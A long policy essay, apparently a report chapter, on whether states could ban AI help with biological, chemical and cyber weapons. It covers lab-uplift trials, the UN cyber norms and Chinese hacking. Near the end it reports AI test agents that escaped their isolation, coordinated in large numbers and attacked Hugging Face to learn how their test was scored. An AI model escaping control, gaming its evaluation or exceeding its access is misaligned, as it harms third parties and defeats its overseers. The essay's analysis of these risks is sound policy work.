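How much this gap matters depends on how much uplift the models give. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do them.

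Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

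The range is so wide because few participants finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also had an easier task than a terrorist would, because they did not have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory.

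In November 2026, researchers from RAND, an American think tank, and SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models, published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at one task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that poor laboratory skills were the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt.

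So the success rate at the laboratory step may have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the first count implied. The models had often given bad advice, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. We can't infer that 41 per cent of all participants would succeed with good advice, since those who chose wrongly may also have been less careful in the laboratory. Even so, the trial is now only weak evidence that a lack of practical skill will keep novices from building a virus. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

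AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and experts without it 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, so the novices got much less out of the models than they could have.

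AI may also help experts do things that nobody could do before. A team led by the Stanford researcher Brian Hie used Evo, an AI system trained on genetic sequences, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The paper, published in *Science* in August 2026, is strong evidence that a model can design a working virus, but much weaker evidence about weapons. The team started from a small, well-studied virus that cannot infect people and had skilled biologists to build the designs, and Evo's developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports Hie's view that newer versions could help fight cancer but also create new toxins.

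### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked Matsumoto and the Tokyo subway with sarin, was the fullest test before chatbots of what a private group could do with such weapons. It had thousands of followers, plenty of money and members with university training in chemistry and biology, and it worked for several years with little police interference. Yet its biological weapons failed. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin caused no known illness, and the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a vaccine strain practically harmless to people. It did better with chemistry, but the plant it built to make tonnes of sarin never worked properly. The impure sarin it released in Tokyo in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, far short of what the cult had wanted.

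Aum had money and access to published science but lacked practical experience. It preferred loyal insiders to outside specialists who might have supplied that experience. With a good AI model, the cult might have learned that it had the wrong strain. The model would have been less useful for running a leaky factory in secret or dealing with a leader who wanted quick results.

A group today could avoid some of Aum's difficulties by paying others to do the laboratory work. SFist notes that companies sell synthetic DNA, that customers can outsource experiments in parts, and that chatbots can help coordinate the steps. However, each supplier could notice and refuse a suspicious order. Governments could require DNA companies to screen their orders even without agreeing on a rule for AI, and Gounder lists DNA screening as one of the gaps in current American rules.

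### Three ways to write the ban

If states did want a red line for AI models, they could forbid a use, a capability or a behaviour:

- **Use:** nobody may use an AI model to make a biological or chemical weapon.
- **Capability:** no developer may build or release a model able to give an untrained person more than a set amount of help in making one.
- **Behaviour:** no developer may offer the public a model that gives such help when asked.

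Each rule would have to deal with vaccine laboratories, government defence research, public chatbots and open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it.

| Case | Ban by use | Ban by capability | Ban by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine laboratory | Work continues | Loses the model unless it has a licence | Keeps the model, but it may refuse some honest questions |
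| State biodefence programme | Lawful if the purpose really is defence | Loses the model unless states exempt themselves | Untouched if it runs its own private model |
| Open-weight release | User guilty, developer usually not | Developer may not release it | Developer complies at first, but users can remove the safeguards |
| Misused public model | User guilty once someone finds out | Everyone loses the model | Developer responsible if the safeguards are too weak |

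The ban by use would be easiest for states to accept, since it adds little to what they have already promised. But it shares an old weakness of the general-purpose criterion, which is that purpose is hard to determine. Even a company that can read its users' conversations may not know what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Gounder counts five biology cases in it. In one, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic said the researchers had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. It banned the accounts but remained unsure of the researchers' aims, and a foreign government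 would have had even less evidence to judge them by. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their countries.

A ban based on capability would resemble the thresholds that companies already set for themselves. Anthropic uses two. A model reaches CB-1 when it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards because, Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. In the system card, the safety document released with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. A company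 can make such a fine judgement about its own product, but rival governments would need a measurement that they all trusted.

The 2025 trial shows that such a measurement is still far off. If a treaty forbade models that double an untrained person's chance of success at a laboratory task, the trial's estimate would be too uncertain to show whether the models it tested were legal. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Its results came out six months after the experiment ended, by which time companies had released newer models. Tests on a computer are faster and cheaper, but they have overstated how much novices can do in a laboratory.

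States would also have to agree on how much help is too much. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A government could treat that risk as a reason for a ban or accept it for the sake of new medicines.

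The ban defined by a model's behaviour is the easiest to check. The microbiologist David Relman and the genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt found weak safeguards by questioning chatbots. Outside testers can look for violations in the same way, without entering a data centre or learning how the model works, which largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. A rule would therefore have to specify which answers count as help, but publishing that list would be close to publishing a manual. Governments would probably need a small group of cleared testers. They would probably also have to permit some rate of failure, since determined users sometimes get past any safeguard.

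Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic's latest models restrict some biological research that could also be used to make weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO. A vaccine laboratory could ask for verified access, as customers do for controlled chemicals, but small laboratories in poorer countries may struggle to get it, which would add to the dispute over Western export restrictions. Forbidden answers are also not always easy to recognise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design tools by themselves. A request to run such a tool may be hard for a safeguard to distinguish from ordinary programming.

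A ban defined by behaviour fails for open-weight models. The developer can't watch what users do with their copies, close their accounts or recall the model, and users can retrain a copy to stop refusing at a small fraction of the cost of building one. The last practical chance for control is before release, when the developer must judge what the model could do without any safeguards, so a rule for open-weight models has to be based on capability. A single country that refused to join could also undo much of the benefit, because a model released there would be available everywhere. The chemical convention could more easily tolerate a few states outside it, because their stockpiles stayed where they were.

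The most workable arrangement is probably for states to keep the present ban on use, require companies to put effective safeguards on the models they run for the public, and reserve capability tests for models whose weights a developer wants to publish. This would leave vaccine laboratories mostly free to work and would bind companies through national law. It would do little about a state biodefence programme with a private model. To learn about such a programme, governments would still depend on defectors and spies, as they did with the Soviet one.

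### What UN bodies and the OPCW have said

International bodies have so far treated AI mainly as something to monitor and use. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by 15 experts from 14 member states, concludes that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. The experts pay particular attention to automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely, because these may remove some of the signs governments now use to recognise a chemical weapons programme.

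None of the 16 recommendations would prohibit a model. Several would have the OPCW use AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. Another would have its staff use AI to look for new ways to make known chemical weapons, especially from uncontrolled chemicals, so that inspectors know what to expect. The purpose test would permit this work because it is protective, but a strict ban by capability would deny these tools to inspectors as well as everyone else.

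Scientific advice on the biological side is less settled. In February 2024 IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to try out a scientific advisory body for the convention, using AI as the trial topic. The experts called for continuous review of AI. The convention's members have not yet approved such a body. Meanwhile, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) has organised briefings for them, beginning with *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), and in August it held talks on how a permanent body might work (UNIDIR, 2026).

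Other proposals would use AI to strengthen the convention. SIPRI (2026) examines how AI could help with states' reports on their biological activities. In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States also asked other governments to join the AI verification initiative that President Trump announced, according to SIPRI's account of 2025. These efforts concern what states disclose about themselves and would not set limits on what a company's chatbot may say.

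The OPCW group recommends that the organisation list signs of AI misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions on platforms that plan chemical syntheses, or attempts to ask sensitive questions anonymously. The list is meant for national authorities, but the companies that run the platforms see the questions first. Unless governments require those companies to look for the signs and report them, the authorities may never hear of them.

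## What agreed limits on state hacking have achieved

Laws based on a nearly universal treaty prohibit making nerve agent, with or without a chatbot's help, but no such treaty forbids governments to hack one another. Since 2015 governments have agreed on some voluntary limits, while their armed forces and intelligence agencies have continued to hack every day. Hacking is therefore a good test of what a norm can achieve when states still want the weapon and there are no inspections.

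### The eleven norms of 2015

In June 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel, agreed on eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists them.

Three of the norms concern what states should not do. A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. It should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public. It also should not harm the computers of another state's "authorized emergency response teams", or use its own teams for attacks. These teams repair networks after a hack, so their protection is similar to what Henry Dunant wanted for medics in war.

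The other eight are mostly about cooperation and sensible precautions. States should work together on stability, consider all the evidence before blaming anyone, help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help from a state under attack, keep malicious tools from spreading, and report software flaws so that others can fix them.

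The United States had pressed for the norms on infrastructure and response teams, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. The infrastructure norm covers only operations "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", so in wartime an army can still argue that a power station supplying a military base is a lawful target. Each government may decide which infrastructure counts as critical. None of the eleven norms forbids ordinary spying, such as breaking into a power company's network to look around without damaging anything.

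In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the norms. In March 2021 a working group open to every member reaffirmed them by consensus in the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group*, and a smaller group of experts followed with its own consensus report in May. The share of governments supporting the norms passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states almost at once. But a government gives up very little by supporting a voluntary norm, so the level of support is weak evidence of how governments behave.

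### A treaty or the existing law

The UN's earlier groups on hacking all had fixed terms. At the end of 2025 the General Assembly replaced them with a permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the July meeting, where delegates worried about ransomware, attacks on undersea cables and hospitals, and criminals who work for governments. The mechanism's two thematic groups, one on new threats to infrastructure and one on helping states defend themselves, are due to meet in December.

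UNIDIR (2026) describes the mechanism as "permanent, open and inclusive", but a single government can exclude an outside organisation by objecting to it. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 applicants were excluded, and that Russia had objected to 43 of those 50. Those excluded include security companies, which often detect an attack before any government does. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reports that Russia considered some applicants politically biased, and that European states turned away some Russian groups.

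*Kommersant* also reports that the main dispute in July was over whether the rules should be legally binding, as Russia and several other countries want, or stay voluntary, as most Western governments, led by the United States, prefer. The disagreement is an old one, and Russia, China and four Central Asian states had already proposed an international code of conduct by the time the experts met in 2015. Supporters of a treaty say that voluntary norms bind nobody and that existing law was not written for computers. Western governments answer that the UN Charter and the laws of war apply whether a state destroys a dam with a bomb or a computer program.

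Western governments also suspect the motives behind a treaty. Mazanec, a defence analyst for the US government, thinks Russia may want one to keep out what it regards as propaganda (*Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*, 2015). He compares this with the Soviet Union's support for the Biological Weapons Convention while it was secretly building a huge arsenal. Russia's delegate gave his suspicion some support in a speech in July by naming interference in internal affairs among the gravest dangers.

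The Western position also has a weakness, because governments disagree about what existing law requires. In June 2017 another UN expert group broke up without a report, after Cuba objected that language on self-defence would legitimise military responses to hacking. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that states have never applied even the agreed rule about territory. It cites the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which it estimates have taken $75 billion from victims since 2020. Police have raided some compounds, so "never" is too strong. But the compounds' locations are well known, so the failure to close them has little to do with the difficulty of tracing hackers.

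A treaty would face the same obstacles. The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so the United States can block one. A treaty that nobody could verify would probably do little to restrain Russia, just as the biological convention did little to restrain the Soviet Union, which ran a secret weapons program after joining it.

### Three tests of the infrastructure norm

On 23 December 2015, the same day the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. In December 2016, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The European Union did not impose sanctions on the Russian military intelligence unit it held responsible until July 2020. American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers that October, but none has stood trial.

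NotPetya did far more damage. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the cost at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military. The United States imposed sanctions in March, mostly on people and agencies already under sanctions. Russia denies responsibility for NotPetya and for the attacks on the grid.

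In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a Chinese hacking group that it called Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and American agencies said in February 2024 that it had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because the networks held little that a spy would want, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. The FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers. China denied involvement and accused American agencies of inventing the story.

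It is doubtful that Volt Typhoon broke the infrastructure norm, since the group apparently did not damage or interrupt anything. The United States may make similar preparations. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied it. If both reports are right, governments may actually accept that a state can prepare to switch off another's electricity as long as it does not do so. That would resemble the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas but let states keep stockpiles.

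### Why attribution is slow and contested

Establishing who carried out a hack, known as attribution, usually takes longer than identifying a nerve agent in a laboratory. Attackers work through hijacked computers in other countries, so tracing an attack to the last machine in the chain proves little about who was behind it. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, explains that the company's analysts never find a "smoking gun" and have to accumulate clues over time. They look at which tools a group reuses, the language settings in its software, the hours it works, and who would want the data it takes.

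Attacks are easier to trace when hackers are careless. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced one group to the Chinese army partly because its members had used the army's hacking infrastructure to log in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts. But skilled attackers can plant false clues. Malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code resembling North Korea's, though American prosecutors later charged Russian officers with the attack.

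Identifying the hackers still does not show who gave the order. FireEye found that Chinese hacking groups included army units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it often couldn't tell how far the government directed them. This is a particular problem for norms that forbid states to "knowingly support" an activity, because what officials knew is the hardest thing to prove.

Governments with better evidence may not want to publish it because doing so, like requesting a challenge inspection, could reveal how their spies work. The UN experts said in 2015 that accusers should substantiate their charges, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. No international body examines evidence of hacking as the OPCW's laboratories examine evidence of chemical attacks. Other countries therefore tend to believe whichever side they already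 trust, as they did over Sverdlovsk and yellow rain.

However, governments have become faster at attributing attacks. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite owned by the company Viasat. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia within eleven weeks, compared with nearly eight months for NotPetya. Russia kept attacking Ukrainian networks, which suggests that slow attribution was not the main reason attackers went unpunished.

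### The pledge against commercial theft

The best-documented attempt to limit hacking concerned theft rather than sabotage. For years American officials had accused China of stealing companies' secrets and handing them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking, and by September newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing some against Chinese companies.

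On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for commercial advantage, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, they also agreed that officials would meet twice a year to review how each side responded to the other's requests for help. Brookings' *To hack or not to hack* quotes Obama as saying at the press conference that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. So the pledge required no change in American practice, and it left both countries free to steal military secrets. Britain soon made a similar agreement with China, the G20 countries endorsed the principle, and Australia made its own agreement with China in April 2017.

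FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and June 2016, 182 of them into American networks. The number of intrusions under way in a month fell from just over 70 at the peak in September 2013 to about 10 by early September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). That is a drop of about 86 per cent before the presidents met. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the total drop at 90 per cent over two years, so the pledge itself can explain little of the decline.

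The hacking continued after the pledge, and FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It described ten examples and did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them, though in several the hackers had gathered files as if to remove them. Some of the files concerned navigation, which is useful to both navies and shipping companies, so even a confirmed theft might not have broken the pledge.

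FireEye could see only what happened on its customers' networks and a few others. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* says that nobody can know the true number of intrusions for certain. But FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline, because it sold protection against hackers. That August it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, which executives blamed on the fall in Chinese activity. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also reported less Chinese hacking.

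There are several explanations for the decline:

- **American pressure.** John Carlin, who oversaw the prosecutions, credited the combination of charges, sanctions and diplomacy. The timing fits, because the steady decline began around the time of the May 2014 charges.
- **Army reform.** Xi was centralising the army's hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for private profit, which included selling stolen secrets. James Lewis, the sceptic about an AI agreement, said that China kept the pledge because it was "trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". Lewis had been a consultant to the UN expert group that wrote the eleven norms.
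- **Better concealment.** Chinese hackers may have stopped taking everything they could find and concentrated on fewer targets, which would make them harder to detect.
- **A useful rival.** An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, suggests that American accusations helped Xi by exposing hackers who were working outside his control.

Another Lawfare article gives the pledge more credit. It argues that private security companies acted as inspectors, because their counts of break-ins showed each government that the other was keeping its word. This idea is useful for any ban in cyberspace, since companies can detect break-ins on their customers' networks without entering a foreign government's offices. But the article says break-ins fell rapidly to almost nothing after the agreement, while FireEye saw the agreement as just one point in a change that had been under way for years.

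Comparing countries would help separate these explanations. If the pledge or the threat of American sanctions had been the main cause, intrusions should have fallen most in the United States, whereas army reform or better concealment would have reduced the count everywhere. FireEye found that intrusions fell in 25 other countries as well as the United States, which counts somewhat against the pledge as the main cause. But FireEye did not publish separate monthly figures for American and other victims, so its report does not show whether the decline was larger in the United States.

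Later evidence is less favourable to China. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found few intrusions that plainly broke the wording of China's promise, but suggests that the word "knowingly" had encouraged China to use hackers whose ties to the state it could deny. In December 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* announced charges against two men who, prosecutors said, had worked with a Chinese civilian intelligence agency. Prosecutors said the men belonged to a group that broke into companies managing other firms' computers and, through them, reached clients in at least 12 countries. They said this campaign began around 2014 and the group's hacking continued into 2018. Britain and the United States said the campaign broke China's promise.

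The charges are allegations, and they don't show how much the group stole after September 2015 or which Chinese companies benefited. Still, they fit the suspicion that China moved commercial spying from the army to more skilful agencies. The pledge may have made Chinese hacking more discreet for a while, perhaps because Xi already wanted what it required. Lewis's assessment fits the view that states give up what they can do without. He thought China as a whole lost little by ending such thefts, though particular companies and army units lost a lot.

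### Mazanec's prediction

In the summer of 2015, just as these agreements were taking shape, Mazanec responded to two writers who claimed that great powers would inevitably agree on rules for cyberspace. He looked at chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons, and concluded that norms against a new weapon grow mainly when powerful states think the norms serve their interests. States quickly abandon a young norm when an enemy breaks it, as they did with gas in the First World War and with bombing in the Second.

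He judged from military doctrine and spending that China, Russia and the United States each expected to gain more from cyber attacks than from giving them up. He also listed conditions that had made earlier norms easier or harder to establish.

| Condition | Mazanec's view of cyber attack in 2015 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| A link to older norms | Difficult, because cyberspace is so new | States agree that the UN Charter applies, but dispute what it requires |
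| A rule made before the weapon is in use | Too late, after 16 significant attacks between 2006 and 2013 | Attacks on power grids and satellite services |
| Weak defences | Create interest in norms, but make retaliation tempting | More talks and a permanent UN body, with little restraint |
| One dominant state, or slow spread | Neither, because the tools are cheap and many states want them | Governments complain that companies sell hacking tools |

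He was too pessimistic about what states would agree to. He saw hardly any consensus beyond a tentative one on applying the laws of war, yet by the end of September states had agreed to the eleven norms, and the US and China had made their pledge. He was more accurate about how states would behave. He also expected any norm to cover use and not development, which matches how governments treat Volt Typhoon and similar preparations. He thought better attribution might help a norm spread, but so far faster attribution has not made governments noticeably more restrained.

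Strategic bombing is probably Mazanec's best comparison. Bombers could not easily hit factories without hitting homes, and a cyberattack on an army's communications may hit a network that civilians also use. Mazanec expected agencies such as the NSA to resist limits, just as Legro found that the Royal Air Force built its plans around bombers despite public horror. The weakness of Mazanec's theory is that almost any result could fit it, since one can always say that a successful norm served somebody's interests. He reduces this problem by looking at doctrine and spending, which he could measure before knowing the outcome.

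### What would show that the norms restrain anyone

The norms might be restraining governments without outsiders knowing, because cancelled operations can stay secret. The best evidence would be internal records like those Tannenwald used, in which officials had a useful operation ready and rejected it because other states would consider it wrong. Such records can be hard to interpret, because officials also reject operations out of caution about side effects. In 2003, twelve years before the norms, American planners considered freezing Iraq's bank accounts by hacking but dropped the idea for fear of damaging banks elsewhere, as *The New York Times* reported in 2009.

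Denials are weaker evidence of a norm against state hacking than they were of a norm against gas. Iraq's denials suggested that using gas was shameful, because an army does not normally hide which shells it fires, but intelligence agencies deny nearly everything they do, including spying that no norm forbids. A government that admitted an attack on infrastructure and apologised, or punished the officers responsible, would provide stronger evidence.

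Researchers could also compare protected targets with unprotected ones. If the same hackers regularly spared emergency response teams while attacking other offices of equal value, the norm would be a plausible explanation. No attack on such a team has become nearly as well known as NotPetya, but attackers may have little interest in these teams.

The war in Ukraine is weak evidence that the infrastructure norm restrains states. Russia has struck Ukrainian power stations with missiles and drones since October 2022, so if it has rarely blacked out cities by hacking, respect for the norm is unlikely to be the reason. Missiles do more lasting damage, which could explain the choice. China and the United States may refrain from switching off each other's electricity in peacetime, but fear of retaliation would also explain that. As with poison gas, the norm is easiest to test where the victim cannot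 retaliate in kind. Ukraine had little ability to do so in December 2015, and the norm did not protect its grid.

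## What a prohibition on AI-driven cyber attacks could cover

When governments agreed to limits on state hacking in 2015, they assumed that a person decides whom to attack. By late 2026 AI systems could carry out long attacks by themselves, and in July of that year some of them broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. A ban on AI-driven hacking would therefore have to cover accidental attacks as well as attacks by hostile governments.

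### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Some of the best public measurements of AI cyber capabilities come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

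By May a newer version of the same model was finishing in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that the newer version completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before.

Both networks were easier targets than most real ones. AISI gave the models access to the networks at the start, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether the models could break into a well-defended system. Its tests are also becoming too easy to show how much models are improving. Only six tasks in its main set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

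Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in April. But if Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic claimed, that makes a ban harder, because at least two companies had the same ability within weeks of each other.

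In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported results against harder targets. In tests led by experts, GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and used them to take control. OpenAI gave the model the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The rating applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged its own product against it, but it had little commercial reason to give an undeserved rating that delayed the release.

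### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence from outside a simulation comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

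METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that the test's designers had not realised were impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says the agents misunderstood the scoring and gained nothing.

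METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days without payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable". The numbers are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's own account describes the same events.

OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed them exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Willison's *Now we have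 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

So for nine days the company responsible for the attack could not have told anyone whose it was. If the target had been a power grid or a military network, the victim's government might have had to respond long before then.

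### Four candidate bans

A ban on all AI-driven hacking would have little chance of success, as a comparison with biological and chemical weapons shows. The four narrower bans below are more realistic. The table rates each by how much armed forces would lose, how easily forbidden conduct can be distinguished from permitted conduct, how likely a violation is to be discovered, and how many parties would have to comply.

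| Ban | Military value of what states give up | Distinguishability | Detection | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on nuclear command systems | High in a surprise attack, but it could provoke the nuclear strike it was meant to prevent | Low, because spying looks like preparation for an attack | Disruption is hard to miss, a quiet break-in is not | Fairly few: nuclear states and their main rivals |
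| Attacks on hospitals and power grids | Low for hospitals, high for grids | High for hospitals, lower for grids that also supply armed forces | Damage is obvious, but the culprit may not be | Many states, as well as criminals |
| Agents that spread without human authorisation | Low while their owners can't control them | Low if the test is authorisation, better if the test is where the agent runs | Victims can find copies, though perhaps late | Anyone who runs capable agents |
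| Release of models above a capability level | High, because defenders also want the models | Low, because the same model finds flaws for both sides | Public release is easy to see, private use is not | A few developers now, probably more soon |

A prohibition could cover cyber attacks on nuclear command systems, which warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Chinese experts worry that AI-enabled hacking could threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In 2021, American and Chinese specialists studied cyber threats to nuclear command together for the Carnegie Endowment. A government planning to strike first would highly value a cyber attack on its rival's command systems. But most of the time, a nuclear state is safer if its rival can see that no missiles are coming and can control its own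 weapons.

The main difficulty is defining what is off limits. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the American nuclear command system is part of a larger one, which also connects senior leaders and keeps the government running in an emergency, and that it depends on equipment on land, at sea, in the air and in space. An intruder looking for ordinary military secrets could therefore appear to be targeting the nuclear forces. Governments could solve this by listing the protected systems, but the list would help an enemy choose targets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security with inspections. Still, this ban looks the most promising of the four, because its success depends on few states and each would gain something.

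**Hospitals and power grids.** Under the UN norms, states should already avoid damaging critical infrastructure. A binding rule would probably work better if it treated hospitals separately from power grids, because disabling a hospital gives an army little advantage and the laws of war already protect hospitals. A power station may supply a weapons factory, so generals will want to keep it as a target.

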